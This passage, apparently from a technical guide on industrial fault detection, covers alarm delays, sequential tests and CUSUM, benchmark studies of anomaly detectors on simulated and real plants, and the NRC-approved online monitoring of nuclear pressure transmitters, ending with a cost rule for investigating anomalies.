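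An off-delay has a similar effect because it keeps the alarm active through a brief return below the limit. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes these settings and allows a different deadband for each limit on the same signal. It also includes a re-alarm time, after which an alarm that is still active becomes unacknowledged again, as if it had just occurred. Without a re-alarm time, a wide deadband or a long off-delay could leave an old alarm on the screen after everyone has stopped looking at it.

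### Adding up the evidence

A limit on single samples ignores evidence that builds up across samples. Forty slightly low samples in a row are strong evidence of a fault, even if none is remarkable alone. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up this evidence to compare two hypotheses, for example that A is healthy and that A reads low by one standard deviation of the residual.

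Let x be the residual in standard deviations, counted as positive when A reads low. Each sample adds the logarithm of how much more probable x is under the fault hypothesis than under the healthy one. For normally distributed errors this is

step = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − ½

Three samples with x at 1.4, 0.3 and 2.1 add 0.9, −0.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.3. Sampling continues until the total crosses one of two limits. They depend on the acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and of a missed one, β. With α at 0.001 and β at 0.01,

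upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(990) = 6.9

lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.01001) = −4.6

The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches the upper limit. If the total reaches the lower limit, the monitor treats A as healthy, resets the total to zero and starts again.

If A really reads low by one standard deviation, the average step is +½, and the total reaches the upper limit after about 14 samples, or 7 minutes. If A is healthy, the average step is −½, and a test ends after about 9 samples, so the monitor completes about 310 tests a day. The false-alarm probability of 0.001 applies to each test, not each sample, so the monitor raises one false alarm every three days. Watching for high readings too requires a second test, which doubles the false-alarm rate.

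A missed alarm matters less when the fault persists, because another test begins at once. The more serious weakness is that the test is tuned to one size of fault. If A reads low by half a standard deviation, the average step is zero and the total has no tendency to rise. An engineer can tune the test to that smaller shift, but detection then takes about 54 samples, or 27 minutes. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, so detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes nearly two hours. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* makes the same point more generally. When the healthy and faulty models are nearly alike, telling them apart may take a large number of measurements, which is a problem where detection has to be fast.

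Another source of delay is that the fault may begin when the total is already near the lower limit. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + x − ½)

CUSUM has only an upper limit, and it can detect a fault that starts at any time. The table compares how the methods detect errors in either direction using the residual A − M. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation, and all the figures assume independent, normally distributed errors.

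| Rule | False alarms | Average delay, shift of 1.1 points | Average delay, shift of 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample beyond 3 standard deviations | 8 a day | 22 minutes | 1 minute |
| Two such samples in a row | 1 in 48 days | 16 hours | 3 minutes |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 6 a day | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| CUSUM, limit 6.9 | 1 a day | 7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Sequential test, limits 6.9 and −4.6 | 4 a week | 7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

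The methods that accumulate evidence are clearly better for small shifts but have almost no advantage for large ones. If A froze while the outlet was blocked, and the level rose from 60 percent to overflowing in 20 minutes, the residual would grow by 2 points a minute, and every rule in the table would detect the fault in a few minutes. The case for a sequential test is therefore strongest for slow instrument drift.

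### When each sample resembles the last

All these figures assume that the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the next, which is rarely true of plant data. A vessel takes time to respond, controllers cause slow oscillations, and a model's error often lasts as long as the conditions that caused it. If a change in feed temperature makes M read 1 point high for an hour, 120 consecutive samples share the same error. The sequential test counts each one as separate evidence and would probably raise an alarm within ten minutes, even though both transmitters are working properly.

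Even mild correlation between samples can cause many false alarms. Suppose the correlation between one sample of the residual and the next is 0.5, so that on average half of any deviation remains 30 seconds later. The effect on the three-standard-deviation limit depends on how the engineer measured the standard deviation. If it comes from a long record, the limit still flags 0.27 percent of healthy samples, but the flags come in bunches. Control charts often calculate it from the differences between consecutive samples. Correlation makes those differences smaller, so the limit is too tight and flags 3.4 percent of healthy samples, or nearly 100 a day.

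Correlation between samples also makes the timer give more false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, after one healthy sample crosses the limit, the chance that the next also crosses it on the same side rises from about 0.1 percent to 6 percent. The two-in-a-row rule then gives a false alarm every two or three days instead of every 48. By a rough calculation, the sequential test's false-alarm probability rises from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent per test, or around a dozen false alarms a day. Disturbances in a distillation column can take tens of minutes to fade, so the correlation between samples 30 seconds apart may be far higher than 0.5.

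One remedy for correlated samples is to test only every fourth one. This reduces the correlation between successive samples from 0.5 to 0.06, but collecting the 14 samples needed to detect a small shift then takes 28 minutes instead of 7.

Another approach, called whitening, is to model the correlation and test only what is left over. *Expert system for testing industrial processes and determining sensor status*, a patent from Argonne National Laboratory, applies this to pairs of sensors at the EBR-II research reactor. The software takes the difference between two sensors' readings, fits the strongest regular waves in it, subtracts them and runs a sequential test on the remainder. In a trial with two healthy neutron detectors, the test was designed for a false-alarm probability of 0.01, and the actual frequency of false alarms was 0.0091.

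Whitening is seldom complete, however. After the eight strongest waves were removed from 136 minutes of data on the power drawn by one of the reactor's pumps, the signal still failed a test for pure random noise. The test statistic fell from 1,940 to 69, but passing required a value below 12.6. The reactor tests were also run at steady full power, when the noise pattern is most stable.

The patent's method first adjusts two signals with different averages so that they have the same average. This removes harmless differences in calibration, but if a sensor is already wrong on the first day, its error becomes part of the baseline.

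The most reliable way to check any formula is to run the complete rule, including its timers, on several weeks of healthy plant data and count the alarms. The count reflects correlation and unusually distributed noise without anyone having to model them, but it doesn't cover conditions that were absent from those weeks.

### How the threshold affects delay

Raising an alarm limit to reduce false alarms increases detection delay nonlinearly. In the example vessel, moving a single-sample limit from three to four standard deviations made a small fault take about 17 times as long to find. *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Mohanty, Ramanan and Gebraeel, 2026) reports a similar pattern with learned models in a simulation of two connected industrial systems. The paper describes the rise in detection delay as exponential when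 the threshold moved from the 75th to the 97.5th percentile of normal scores. The method's accuracy in identifying which system caused the anomaly hardly changed.

In absolute terms, such a detector can be far from practical use. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the first false alarm came after 28 time steps on average, while detecting a real anomaly took 112. An operator would usually get several false alarms before the real one.

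Mohanty and colleagues also tried two thresholds on one day of data from a power-plant test rig, but those results are hard to use because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, the higher threshold lengthened the time to a false alarm for every model, but in the table that time falls from 131 to 71 minutes for their own method.

A detector can be good at telling abnormal samples from normal ones and still raise its alarm too late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on software that learns to control simulated machines by trial and error. The detector that best separated abnormal from normal behaviour took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal validation run, and many abnormal scores were higher than normal for that moment but still below the threshold. For one kind of anomaly, the delay was 323 steps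 in a run of 334. The fastest detector for that anomaly took 73 steps, but it was barely better than chance at telling abnormal samples from normal ones. These machines are not process plants, but the choice of threshold raises the same issue there. Using the maximum normal score guarantees no false alarms on the validation data, but it makes the threshold depend entirely on one extreme score.

### Good scores on a simulated plant

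Most published comparisons of detectors use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, tested 27 neural-network methods on it. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of flagged samples that are truly faulty (precision) and the share of faulty samples that the method flags (recall):

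F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. Every method scored above 0.9, and the best reached 0.970. But an untrained network, included as a baseline, scored 0.933 and ranked in the upper half.

Seven of the trained methods have the same F1 as the untrained network to four decimal places, 0.9333, probably because they all flag every sample. A rule that does this would get exactly that score on a test set where 87.5 percent of the samples are faulty. If this is what happened, much of the ranking reflects how common faults were in the test data, and these monitors would be no use to an operator because they would always be in alarm.

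### The same methods on a pilot plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on real equipment with 26 deep-learning methods and 4 classical ones. The data came from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, with 34 sensors and actuators sampled every 30 seconds. The plant ran with water, a butanol-water mixture, and a more complex reacting mixture. The faults included clogging, overheating, failed instruments and operating errors. Some occurred naturally, and the researchers caused others deliberately.

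| Average over 30 methods | Simulated plant | Pilot plant |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.859 | 0.532 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.906 | 0.361 |

The second measure averages precision over all possible thresholds. No method exceeded an F1 of 0.718 on any of the three pilot-plant data sets.

Even these figures may overstate the detectors' performance, because between 25 and 41 percent of the test samples were faulty. Under the ordinary definitions, a rule that flagged everything would have an average F1 of about 0.50 on these data, and random scores would have a precision–recall area of about 0.34. The researchers used variants of both measures that give credit for overlapping intervals, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that the average trained method did little better than these untrained baselines.

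Hartung and colleagues attribute the fall to three differences from the simulator. Real faults develop gradually instead of appearing as sudden steps, sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher, and the controllers partly compensate for a fault, so the controlled quantity stays close to normal while the valves and heaters work harder. The controller in the example vessel hides a drift in A in the same way. Because of this compensation, the researchers recommend including the controllers' outputs in the model. They also point out that faults in distillation develop over 10 to 60 minutes, so reliable alarms require some delay.

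Hartung and colleagues (2026) conclude that deep learning outperforms classical methods on real data, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The paper compares an average F1 of 0.624 for deep methods with 0.562 for classical ones. The first figure averages the top deep-learning score on each of three data sets, whichever method achieved it, while the second uses the same classical method throughout. According to the supporting information, the best single deep method averages 0.590, and no deep method beats the best classical method on all three data sets. On the precision–recall measure, the classical methods as a group rank first.

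### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

F1 is also less useful for a control room because it is normally calculated at whichever threshold gives a good score, without checking how many false alarms that threshold would cause. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne, instead fixed the false-alarm rate first. A detector that decides every 30 seconds raises about 3 false alarms a day if the rate is 0.1 percent of normal samples, and about 29 if it is 1 percent. The main results use 0.1 percent, which was chosen before any results were known.

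The study applied 11 detectors to the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 signals, and to a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, which has 143. They fall into four families:

- The classical detectors are Hotelling's T-squared, the PCA prediction error, a change-point detector that looks for sudden changes, and an isolation forest, which scores a sample by how easily random splits separate it from the rest.
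- The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings.
- The dependency detectors, of which there are two, learn which signals normally move together.
- The causal detectors, of which there are three, try to learn which signals drive which others.

To represent deliberate interference, Blakely added artificial disturbances to recordings of normal operation. The same procedure generated the disturbances for both plants and scaled them to each signal's usual range. Seven kinds could run on both plants, and two more only on the sodium loop. The main results use a severity at which the signals moved well away from their usual values but stayed within their permitted range. A high or low limit on each signal caught none of these disturbances.

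The table gives the share of disturbed samples that each detector family flagged. Each figure is an average over the seven disturbances that both plants share, using the family's best detector for each disturbance.

| Family | Simulated plant | Sodium loop |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Causal | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Dependency | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Neural | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The classical family flagged every disturbed sample for six of the seven disturbances on the simulator and for five on the real sodium loop. Almost all of the drop in its detection rate between the two plants came from one disturbance, where the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The neural family's detection rate did not exceed 0.12 for any disturbance on the sodium loop. Every family missed the same disturbance on both plants.

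Detectors that ranked higher on the simulator tended to rank higher on the loop, although about 22 percent of pairs switched order. Detection rates carried over less well. The statistical support for the ranking pattern is thin, and it weakens further when the calculation uses only the main severity level. A simulator may help an engineer shortlist detectors, but it is a poor guide to how many faults a detector will catch.

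A detector's average score can also hide the kinds of fault it misses. The change-point detector scores how quickly signals change, so a constant offset barely affects its score, and it did no better than chance on a disturbance of that kind. When a sensor froze at a wrong value, the detector scored the frozen signal as less anomalous than a healthy one, because a frozen signal has no noise. Detectors that measure the signal's level, such as the PCA prediction error, found the same fault easily. At Buncefield, where the gauge stuck, a monitor that checked only for sudden changes would have found nothing. Two simple detectors that measure different things may therefore be more useful than one with a better average score.

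The study's most important limitation for a plant is that its test periods lay inside the training period and its thresholds came from data the detectors had already seen. The results therefore do not show how well the detectors would work on new data. Blakely did not measure the effect of this overlap, which may differ between model families because neural networks fit their training data more closely than simple models do.

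The detection rates are also measured per sample rather than per event, so the low rates for the neural detectors do not mean that they would have missed every event. A 20-minute disturbance contains 40 samples. If these were independent, a detector with a 12 percent detection rate would almost certainly flag at least one, and a detector with a 1 percent rate would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so. Similarly, some detectors give only one score for many samples, so they raise fewer alarms at the same false-alarm rate.

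The comparison between families was also uneven, because the classical family had four chances to produce the best result and the others effectively had two each. Blakely set most of the detectors' options once instead of tuning them for each plant, whereas Hartung and colleagues searched for good settings for every method. Neural networks have many settings, so this may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The real plant also ran a different process from the simulator, so the design cannot show how much of the fall came from moving to real data.

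Neither study covers start-ups or shutdowns. Hartung and colleagues removed them from their data, and the sodium loop's record contained none. Blakely expects that flexible models might do better than classical ones in these conditions, because a fixed threshold suits a plant that stays in one state, but the study doesn't test this. The missing conditions include some of the most dangerous ones, such as the start-up during which the Texas City tower overflowed.

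These results suggest starting with T-squared, the PCA prediction error and a CUSUM on the most important residuals for a plant in steady operation. A neural network would then be worth adopting only if it catches more faults on the plant's own data with the same number of false alarms.

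## Limits set by how much measurement error is safe

Thresholds based on noise show whether a residual is unusual, but an unusual residual can be harmless. Suppose transmitter A in the example vessel reads half a point low. If the noise is independent, the average of an hour's residuals has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so an hour of data is enough to establish the error. The error hardly matters, though, because a vessel half a point fuller than intended is in no danger.

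A's error can also become dangerous before anyone can be statistically sure that A is faulty. Suppose the learned estimate M can be wrong by 2 points for hours after the feed changes, and the vessel is safe only if A's error is at most 3 points. A residual of 2 points is then ordinary, and averaging does not help because M's error persists. If A reads 4 points low while M is 2 points low, the residual is still only 2, but A's error is above the safe limit.

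Engineers can instead start from the measurement error that the safety analysis allows and work back to a limit on the residual. Nuclear power stations are a well-documented case, because the companies that run them must show in advance that an automatic shutdown will act in time even if its instruments are somewhat inaccurate.

### From the safety limit to the trip setpoint

The calculation starts from a safety limit, such as a pressure that the reactor must not exceed. The analytical limit lies below it and is the value at which protection has to begin. The gap between the two allows for delays, such as the time that control rods take to enter the core. The trip setpoint, the reading at which the shutdown actually starts, is lower again because the instrument may be reading low. For a quantity that must not rise too far, the review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives this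 rule:

trip setpoint = analytical limit − (channel uncertainty + margin)

Channel uncertainty is the total error that the transmitter and its electronics may have, and the margin is any extra allowance the plant chooses to add. Independent random errors rarely all reach their worst values together, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They add in full any error with a known direction.

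Suppose the example vessel's high-level trip has its own transmitter, with illustrative errors of 3 points for drift, 2 for temperature, and 1 each for calibration, test equipment and power supply. Their root sum of squares is √(9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 4 points. If a light batch of liquid can also make the transmitter read 1 point low, the channel uncertainty is 5 points. With an analytical limit of 96 percent and a margin of 1 point, the trip setpoint is 96 − 5 − 1, or 90 percent.

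The setpoint therefore includes an allowance for drift. As long as the transmitter's drift and the other errors stay within their allowances, the trip acts before the level reaches 96 percent. The monitor should check that the drift has not used up its allowance.

### Two limits and three zones

The NRC's review describes two limits on the residual. Beyond the smaller one, the maximum acceptable value of deviation (MAVD), the plant schedules a calibration for the next refuelling outage. Beyond the larger one, the allowable deviation value for on-line monitoring (ADVOLM), it declares the instrument inoperable and has to take corrective action, because nobody can be confident that the drift is still within its allowance. If the errors are independent,

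ADVOLM = √(drift² + test equipment² + calibration² − estimate² − single point²)

The first three terms come from the setpoint calculation. The estimate term is the uncertainty of the model's estimate. The single-point term is included because a reactor spends most of its time near one operating state, so the monitor checks only a small part of the transmitter's range. A transmitter could be accurate in that part and wrong near the trip setpoint.

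The drift term also depends on how often anyone looks. If engineers check the residual every 3 months in an 18-month fuel cycle, they may use only 15/18 of the drift allowance, and the rest covers drift before the next check. In the vessel that reduces the drift term from 3 points to 2.5. With an estimate uncertainty of 1.5 points and a single-point penalty of 0.5,

ADVOLM = √(2.5² + 1² + 1² − 1.5² − 0.5²) = √5.75 = 2.4 points

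Subtracting squares is a fairly lenient way to allow for an uncertain estimate. If the residual is 2.4 points and the estimate may be off by 1.5, the transmitter's true error could be 3.9 points, more than the 2.9 that the drift, test-equipment and calibration terms together allow. The review also illustrates a stricter method, in which the estimate's uncertainty is drawn as a band around the residual and the plant acts when the edge of the band reaches the limit. The limit is 2.8 points after deducting the single-point penalty as before, so the plant would act at a residual of 1.3.

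In the review, the MAVD is a value slightly below the ADVOLM, chosen by engineering judgement. But the NRC's conditions of 2000 require 95 percent confidence that drift is no larger than the setpoint calculation assumes whenever the residual is within the MAVD. In the example, an MAVD of 1.3 points is a reasonable way to meet that condition.

| Smoothed residual | Zone | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
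| Up to 1.3 points | Acceptable | Leaves the transmitter alone |
| 1.3 to 2.4 points | Needs calibration | Calibrates it at the next outage |
| More than 2.4 points | Inoperable | Stops relying on it and takes corrective action |

These limits depend far more on the uncertainty of the estimate than on random noise. Drift is slow, so engineers can smooth the residual over a long period, and a sequential test that saves a few minutes helps little. In the review's illustration of a transmitter drifting slowly over six years, a narrower uncertainty band postpones both the calibration and the declaration of inoperability by almost a year. In the vessel, an estimate uncertainty above 2.8 points would make the number under the square root negative, so the plant could accept no residual. The review's second volume, also published by the NRC, concludes that monitoring is pointless for extending calibration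 intervals if the model's uncertainty is unknown.

The review advises against removing the drift allowance from a monitored transmitter's setpoint to raise the trip and gain operating room, even if monitoring seems to make the allowance unnecessary. If engineers removed it from the setpoint calculation, they would also have to remove it from the ADVOLM, and the transmitter would have no room to drift before the plant had to declare it inoperable.

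### An approval that went unused

US nuclear plants traditionally calibrated their safety-related transmitters by hand at every refuelling outage. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, fewer than 5 percent of the 50 to 150 instrument channels calibrated had degraded enough to need maintenance. Each calibration cost between $900 and $2,000, and the technician could introduce a fault while doing it.

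In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) proposed using monitoring to extend each sensor's calibration interval to as much as eight years. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle, along with any that the monitor flagged. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff objected that monitoring did not cover an instrument's full range, that its estimates were less accurate than a calibration reference and not traceable to a standard, and that technicians would inspect the instruments less often. EPRI replied that the staff should judge the method as a whole, because a monitor could find a fault soon after it developed, while a manual check might find it a year later.

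In July 2000 the staff accepted the general concept and concluded that, overall, monitoring gave more assurance through an operating cycle than one calibration per outage. They endorsed no particular algorithm and attached 14 requirements. For example, the software had to distinguish a real change in the process from instrument drift, and plants had to exclude instruments that normally sat at the top or bottom of their range. Each plant also had to run a full functional test with simulated signals before every scheduled check. According to EPRI, the approval covered safety-related instruments but left each plant to address various technical issues when it applied to change its operating rules.

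According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the industry could easily satisfy many of the 14 requirements but found a few too restrictive and expensive, so it did not use monitoring to reduce calibrations. Elsewhere, Électricité de France adopted a similar averaging method across its nuclear fleet, and Sizewell B in England began to extend its calibration intervals in the mid-2000s.

### The method approved in 2021

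EPRI had intended monitoring to verify a transmitter's calibration. In 2020 the Tennessee company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) submitted a method that, it told the NRC, only determines whether a transmitter has drifted enough to need a manual check. Technicians make that check with equipment traceable to national standards. This answers part of the earlier objection about accuracy, because the monitoring estimate no longer replaces the reference standard during calibration.

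The approved method is also mathematically simple. AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) instructs plants to use simple averaging and parity space, a technique that checks redundant readings for consistency. Any other model needs separate approval, so the method excludes neural networks and kernel estimators.

The software estimates the true value from each group of redundant transmitters and subtracts that estimate from each transmitter's reading. It does this for start-up, every month of normal operation and shutdown. Start-up and shutdown take the transmitters through more of their range, which gives some evidence about their accuracy nearer the trip setpoint. If that evidence is inadequate, the plant has to keep the transmitter on its old calibration schedule.

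An analyst then looks at the periods in which each transmitter exceeded its limit. At the Vogtle 1 reactor in Georgia, one of three level transmitters on the pressuriser was outside its limit at start-up in October 2018, in every month that followed and at shutdown in 2020, so the decision was easy. If a transmitter exceeds its limit only once or twice in 18 months, the analyst has to consider its location and what else was happening in the plant. AMS recommends flagging it if any doubt remains. AMS thought software could not yet replace the analyst.

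Each transmitter is rated "good" or "bad", and a bad one gets a manual check at the next opportunity, usually the next outage. According to the 2021 *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the flagging limit should be tighter than the tolerance in the plant's setpoint calculations, but not so tight that it flags sound transmitters. If the signal passes through other electronics on its way to the plant computer, the plant must attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show otherwise.

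A limit on drift does not cover a transmitter that is accurate but slow. The draft lists 35 ways in which the common types of transmitter can fail, and drift monitoring can identify 31 of them. The rest need a different test, in which the natural fluctuations in the signal are sampled rapidly, for example 2,000 times a second, to measure how quickly the transmitter follows them. In AMS's examples from two nuclear plants, a blocked sensing line had lengthened the response time from under half a second to more than 10 seconds. In the example vessel, where the level rises by at most 2 points a minute, a 10-second delay adds an error of only a third of a point, but the same delay would be too long for a reactor trip that has to act within seconds.

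The NRC confirmed that the method was acceptable in *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2* (Holonich, 2021), which dates the final evaluation to 11 August 2021. The U.S. Department of Energy sponsored the work, according to its report *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023). A plant still needs the NRC to amend its licence before it can use the method. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists a September 2022 meeting with Southern Nuclear, the operator of Vogtle 1 and 2, about its planned application. The NRC later approved the application, and AMS describes this as the first use of the method. By AMS's latest count, its customers have approval for six reactor units and have applied for another 11.

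### The results from Sizewell B

The main evidence that the method works comes from Sizewell B. Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience* reports that the plant began with about 200 transmitters. For a time the plant used both monitoring and manual calibration, so engineers could compare the two results for the same transmitter. The NRC's draft gives these figures.

| Result | Share of calibrations |
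|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual check agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged the transmitter, manual check found no significant drift | 17.7% |
| Monitoring passed the transmitter, manual check found it bad | 0.5% |

The last figure is a share of all calibrations, not the share of faulty transmitters that the monitor missed. The draft does not give the number of faulty transmitters, but other figures allow a rough calculation. The NRC's earlier review put the share of degraded channels below 5 percent, and AMS estimates that about 10 percent of transmitters need adjustment after a fuel cycle. If 5 percent of 1,000 transmitters were faulty, the monitor would have found 45 of the 50 and missed 5, or one in ten. It would also have flagged 177 good ones, so only a fifth of its flags would have been correct. If 10 percent were faulty, it would have missed one in twenty, and about a third of its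 flags would have been correct.

An operator would soon lose patience with such a monitor, but here a false flag leads only to a calibration that the plant would previously have done anyway. On the same assumptions, 22 to 27 percent of transmitters would need a manual check instead of all of them. This large reduction lets the plant set tight limits without much concern about false flags.

AMS reports a somewhat higher miss rate. Of 921 transmitters monitored up to 2020, the plant counted 11 (1.2 percent) that monitoring passed but manual calibration found to be bad. This may still be an undercount. The count covers the fifth to fifteenth fuel cycles, but an EPRI report that AMS quotes found 12 such cases in the fifth to seventh alone. EPRI and the plant explained 11 of those 12, so the count may leave out some of the explained cases.

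All 12 transmitters had exceeded the upper limit of the manual check. If high and low errors were equally likely, the chance of all 12 falling on the same side would be about 1 in 2,000. EPRI suggested that the calibration equipment itself might have been biased, in which case some of the "missed" transmitters were healthy. Drift shared by a whole group would also put the errors on one side, and averaging would not detect it. However, the NRC staff reviewed the disagreements between monitoring and calibration and found none that pointed to shared drift within a group.

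AMS argues that a miss rate of about 1 percent compares well with manual calibration, because technicians at Sizewell B introduced errors into about 5 percent of transmitters during an outage. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts faults left in place and the second counts new ones. With monitoring, technicians also still calibrate some transmitters. If they calibrate a quarter of them and make errors at the same rate, they introduce errors into a little over 1 percent of all transmitters. Adding the missed faults gives a total of roughly 2 percent, which is still better than 5. AMS sells the monitoring service, and the 5 percent figure comes from the plant's engineers, so an independent measurement from another plant would be useful.

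### The backstop against shared drift

Comparing sensors within a group misses common-mode drift, in which all the sensors drift in the same direction. This happened at the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut between March and October 1987, when oil slowly leaked from the sealed sensing modules of a group of pressure transmitters. The plant stayed within its design limits. In its review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this the only noted case of its kind.

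To catch shared drift, the approved method limits how long a group may run before technicians calibrate at least one of its transmitters by hand. One calibration is enough, because if a transmitter agrees with its group but reads 3 points low against a reference standard, the rest of the group must also be reading about 3 points low.

AMS calculates the backstop from calibration records. In its example, technicians had adjusted a group of three transmitters at 6, 5 and 4 of their 12 checks.

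1. The chance that all three need adjustment at the same check is 0.50 × 0.42 × 0.33, or 0.069.
2. The chance that all three drift in the same direction, if each is equally likely to go up or down, is 1/2² or 0.25.
3. The chance of both is 0.069 × 0.25, or about 0.017, over an average interval of 18 months.
4. The calculation assumes that this chance grows with the square root of time. If the plant accepts a chance of 5 percent, the backstop is 18 × (0.05/0.0173)², or 150 months.

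The backstop may not be shorter than the plant's average calibration interval or longer than the period its records cover. For four containment pressure transmitters at one US reactor, the formula gives 2.4 million years, which the upper limit reduces to 19.5 years. For one group of steam generator level transmitters, which technicians had adjusted at almost every check, the formula gives just under four weeks, which the lower limit raises to 1.4 years.

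A result of 2.4 million years is a sign that the formula leaves something out. It assumes that each transmitter drifts independently, so it calculates the chance that separate drifts coincide. The fault at Millstone had one cause, and the frequency of such faults can't be estimated from a history of independent drifts. The input data are also rough. In the results for the same reactor, technicians made adjustments at 44 percent of checks, while AMS considers that 10 percent of transmitters need them. AMS explains that technicians sometimes adjust a transmitter that is still within tolerance. These extra adjustments shorten the calculated backstop, which is the safer direction for an error.

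The better argument for long backstops is that shared drift is rare in practice. AMS cites an EPRI study of 1,139 instruments at 18 US plants, which found that transmitters were as likely to drift up as down and that redundant ones did not tend to drift together. In a separate submission, AMS states that Sizewell B had no common-mode drift in nearly 16 years of monitoring. These records are good evidence about the transmitters they cover but weaker evidence about a new batch, yet a plant may apply an existing backstop to new transmitters of the same make and model.

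The backstop is also much looser than the earlier scheme. Under EPRI's proposal, technicians would have calibrated one transmitter in every group each fuel cycle, so a shared drift could have lasted about 18 months. British regulators approved a backstop of eight years for Sizewell B in 2006, and the example above allows more than twelve. The NRC staff accepted the approach in their draft but asked plants to explain how they would apply it. A cautious plant could treat the formula's result as an upper bound and choose a shorter interval for groups that a trip depends on.

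### When the reading is missing

All of these limits apply to a residual, which can't be computed without a reading. Software that records a missing residual as zero would show a dead transmitter as healthy.

AMS's procedure removes missing, stuck and saturated data before the analysis. This is sensible for measuring slow drift, but a stuck signal may itself be the fault, as it was at Buncefield, so the software should report what it removes. If a monitoring period produces no usable results, the procedure returns the plant to its ordinary calibration interval, counted from the last valid assessment, so that a lack of data cannot postpone a calibration.

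The same reasoning applies when a controller runs on an estimate for hours. Suppose a damaged cable cuts off both A and B in the example vessel, and the controller switches to M. While the transmitters worked, a growing residual would have revealed an error in M. Without them, a feed change or a drifting flow meter could move M away from the true level undetected. The limit therefore has to apply to how wrong M could have become since its last check.

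Assume that M's error band is 2 points when the signals fail and widens by 0.5 points an hour, and that the safety analysis allows an error of 5 points in the level the controller uses. All three numbers are illustrative. The time available is

(5 − 2) / 0.5 = 6 hours

Even if M looks steady, the monitor must call a person early enough for them to take a new measurement within those six hours. If it takes an hour and a half to reach the vessel and measure the level by hand, the latest safe time to call is 4.5 hours after the failure. The monitor should send a maintenance notice as soon as the signals disappear, then raise an alarm at 4.5 hours if nobody has restored a transmitter or measured the level.

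A hand measurement restarts the calculation. If it is accurate to 1 point and the software corrects M to match it, the band starts at 1 point and takes eight hours to reach 5. Operators can also gain time by lowering the level in the vessel, provided that this does not endanger the pump. Lowering it by 2 points adds 2 points to the allowance against overfilling, which extends the original six hours to ten.

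How fast the band widens is the least certain of the three numbers. The example assumes a constant error in a flow meter, which makes M's error grow in proportion to time. Errors that vary independently from hour to hour partly cancel, so the band grows more slowly. If it still reached 2.5 points after the first hour, it would take just over nine hours to reach 5. Engineers can measure the rate by hiding A and B from the software during normal operation and recording how far M moves from them. Unless that test shows otherwise, steady growth is the safer assumption.

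The six hours also apply only while plant conditions resemble those of the test. If the feedstock changes to one that M has not been tested on, the monitor should call an operator immediately. The calculation also does not protect against sudden events. A blocked outlet can make the vessel overflow in 20 minutes, so the controller should run on M only while the high-level trip has its own working transmitter.

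## When an anomaly is worth a person's attention

The limits described so far account for noise and for how much error the safety analysis allows, but not for the time people spend checking anomalies. Every check takes a person away from other work, but it is useful only if there is a real fault and the person finds it in time.

### The cost rule

Suppose an anomaly has a probability p of coming from a real fault. A check costs c, and a timely check prevents a loss L. The person may arrive too late or look in the wrong place, so let h be the chance that the check succeeds. The expected costs are

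ignoring the anomaly: pL

checking it: c + p(1 − h)L

Checking is cheaper when c is less than phL, so the rule is to investigate when

p > c / (hL)

If a check costs $200, always succeeds and prevents a loss of $200,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent. (These costs are illustrative, like the other figures for the example vessel.) If the check succeeds only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2 percent.

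Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, set out the same comparison for business processes such as loan applications and benefit payments. They added the cost of acting when nothing was wrong. A bank that blocks an honest customer's card, for instance, may lose the customer. If F is that extra cost, the rule becomes

p > (c + F) / (hL + F)

Suppose the vessel's operator responds to every alarm by cutting the inflow, which wastes $5,000 of production if there is no fault. The threshold then rises from 0.1 to 2.5 percent. A procedure that starts with a cheap check, such as measuring the level by hand, can therefore justify far more alarms than one that starts by cutting production.

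The researchers tested this on four sets of business records, choosing the threshold that gave the lowest total cost on past cases and then applying it to later ones. Never raising an alarm was cheapest when the bad outcome cost about as much as the intervention, and always raising one was cheapest when the bad outcome cost far more. The tuned threshold matched or beat both policies in all but one setting, where never raising an alarm was slightly better. But bad outcomes made up 12 to 47 percent of these cases, while a plant may see only a few faults a year.

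### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

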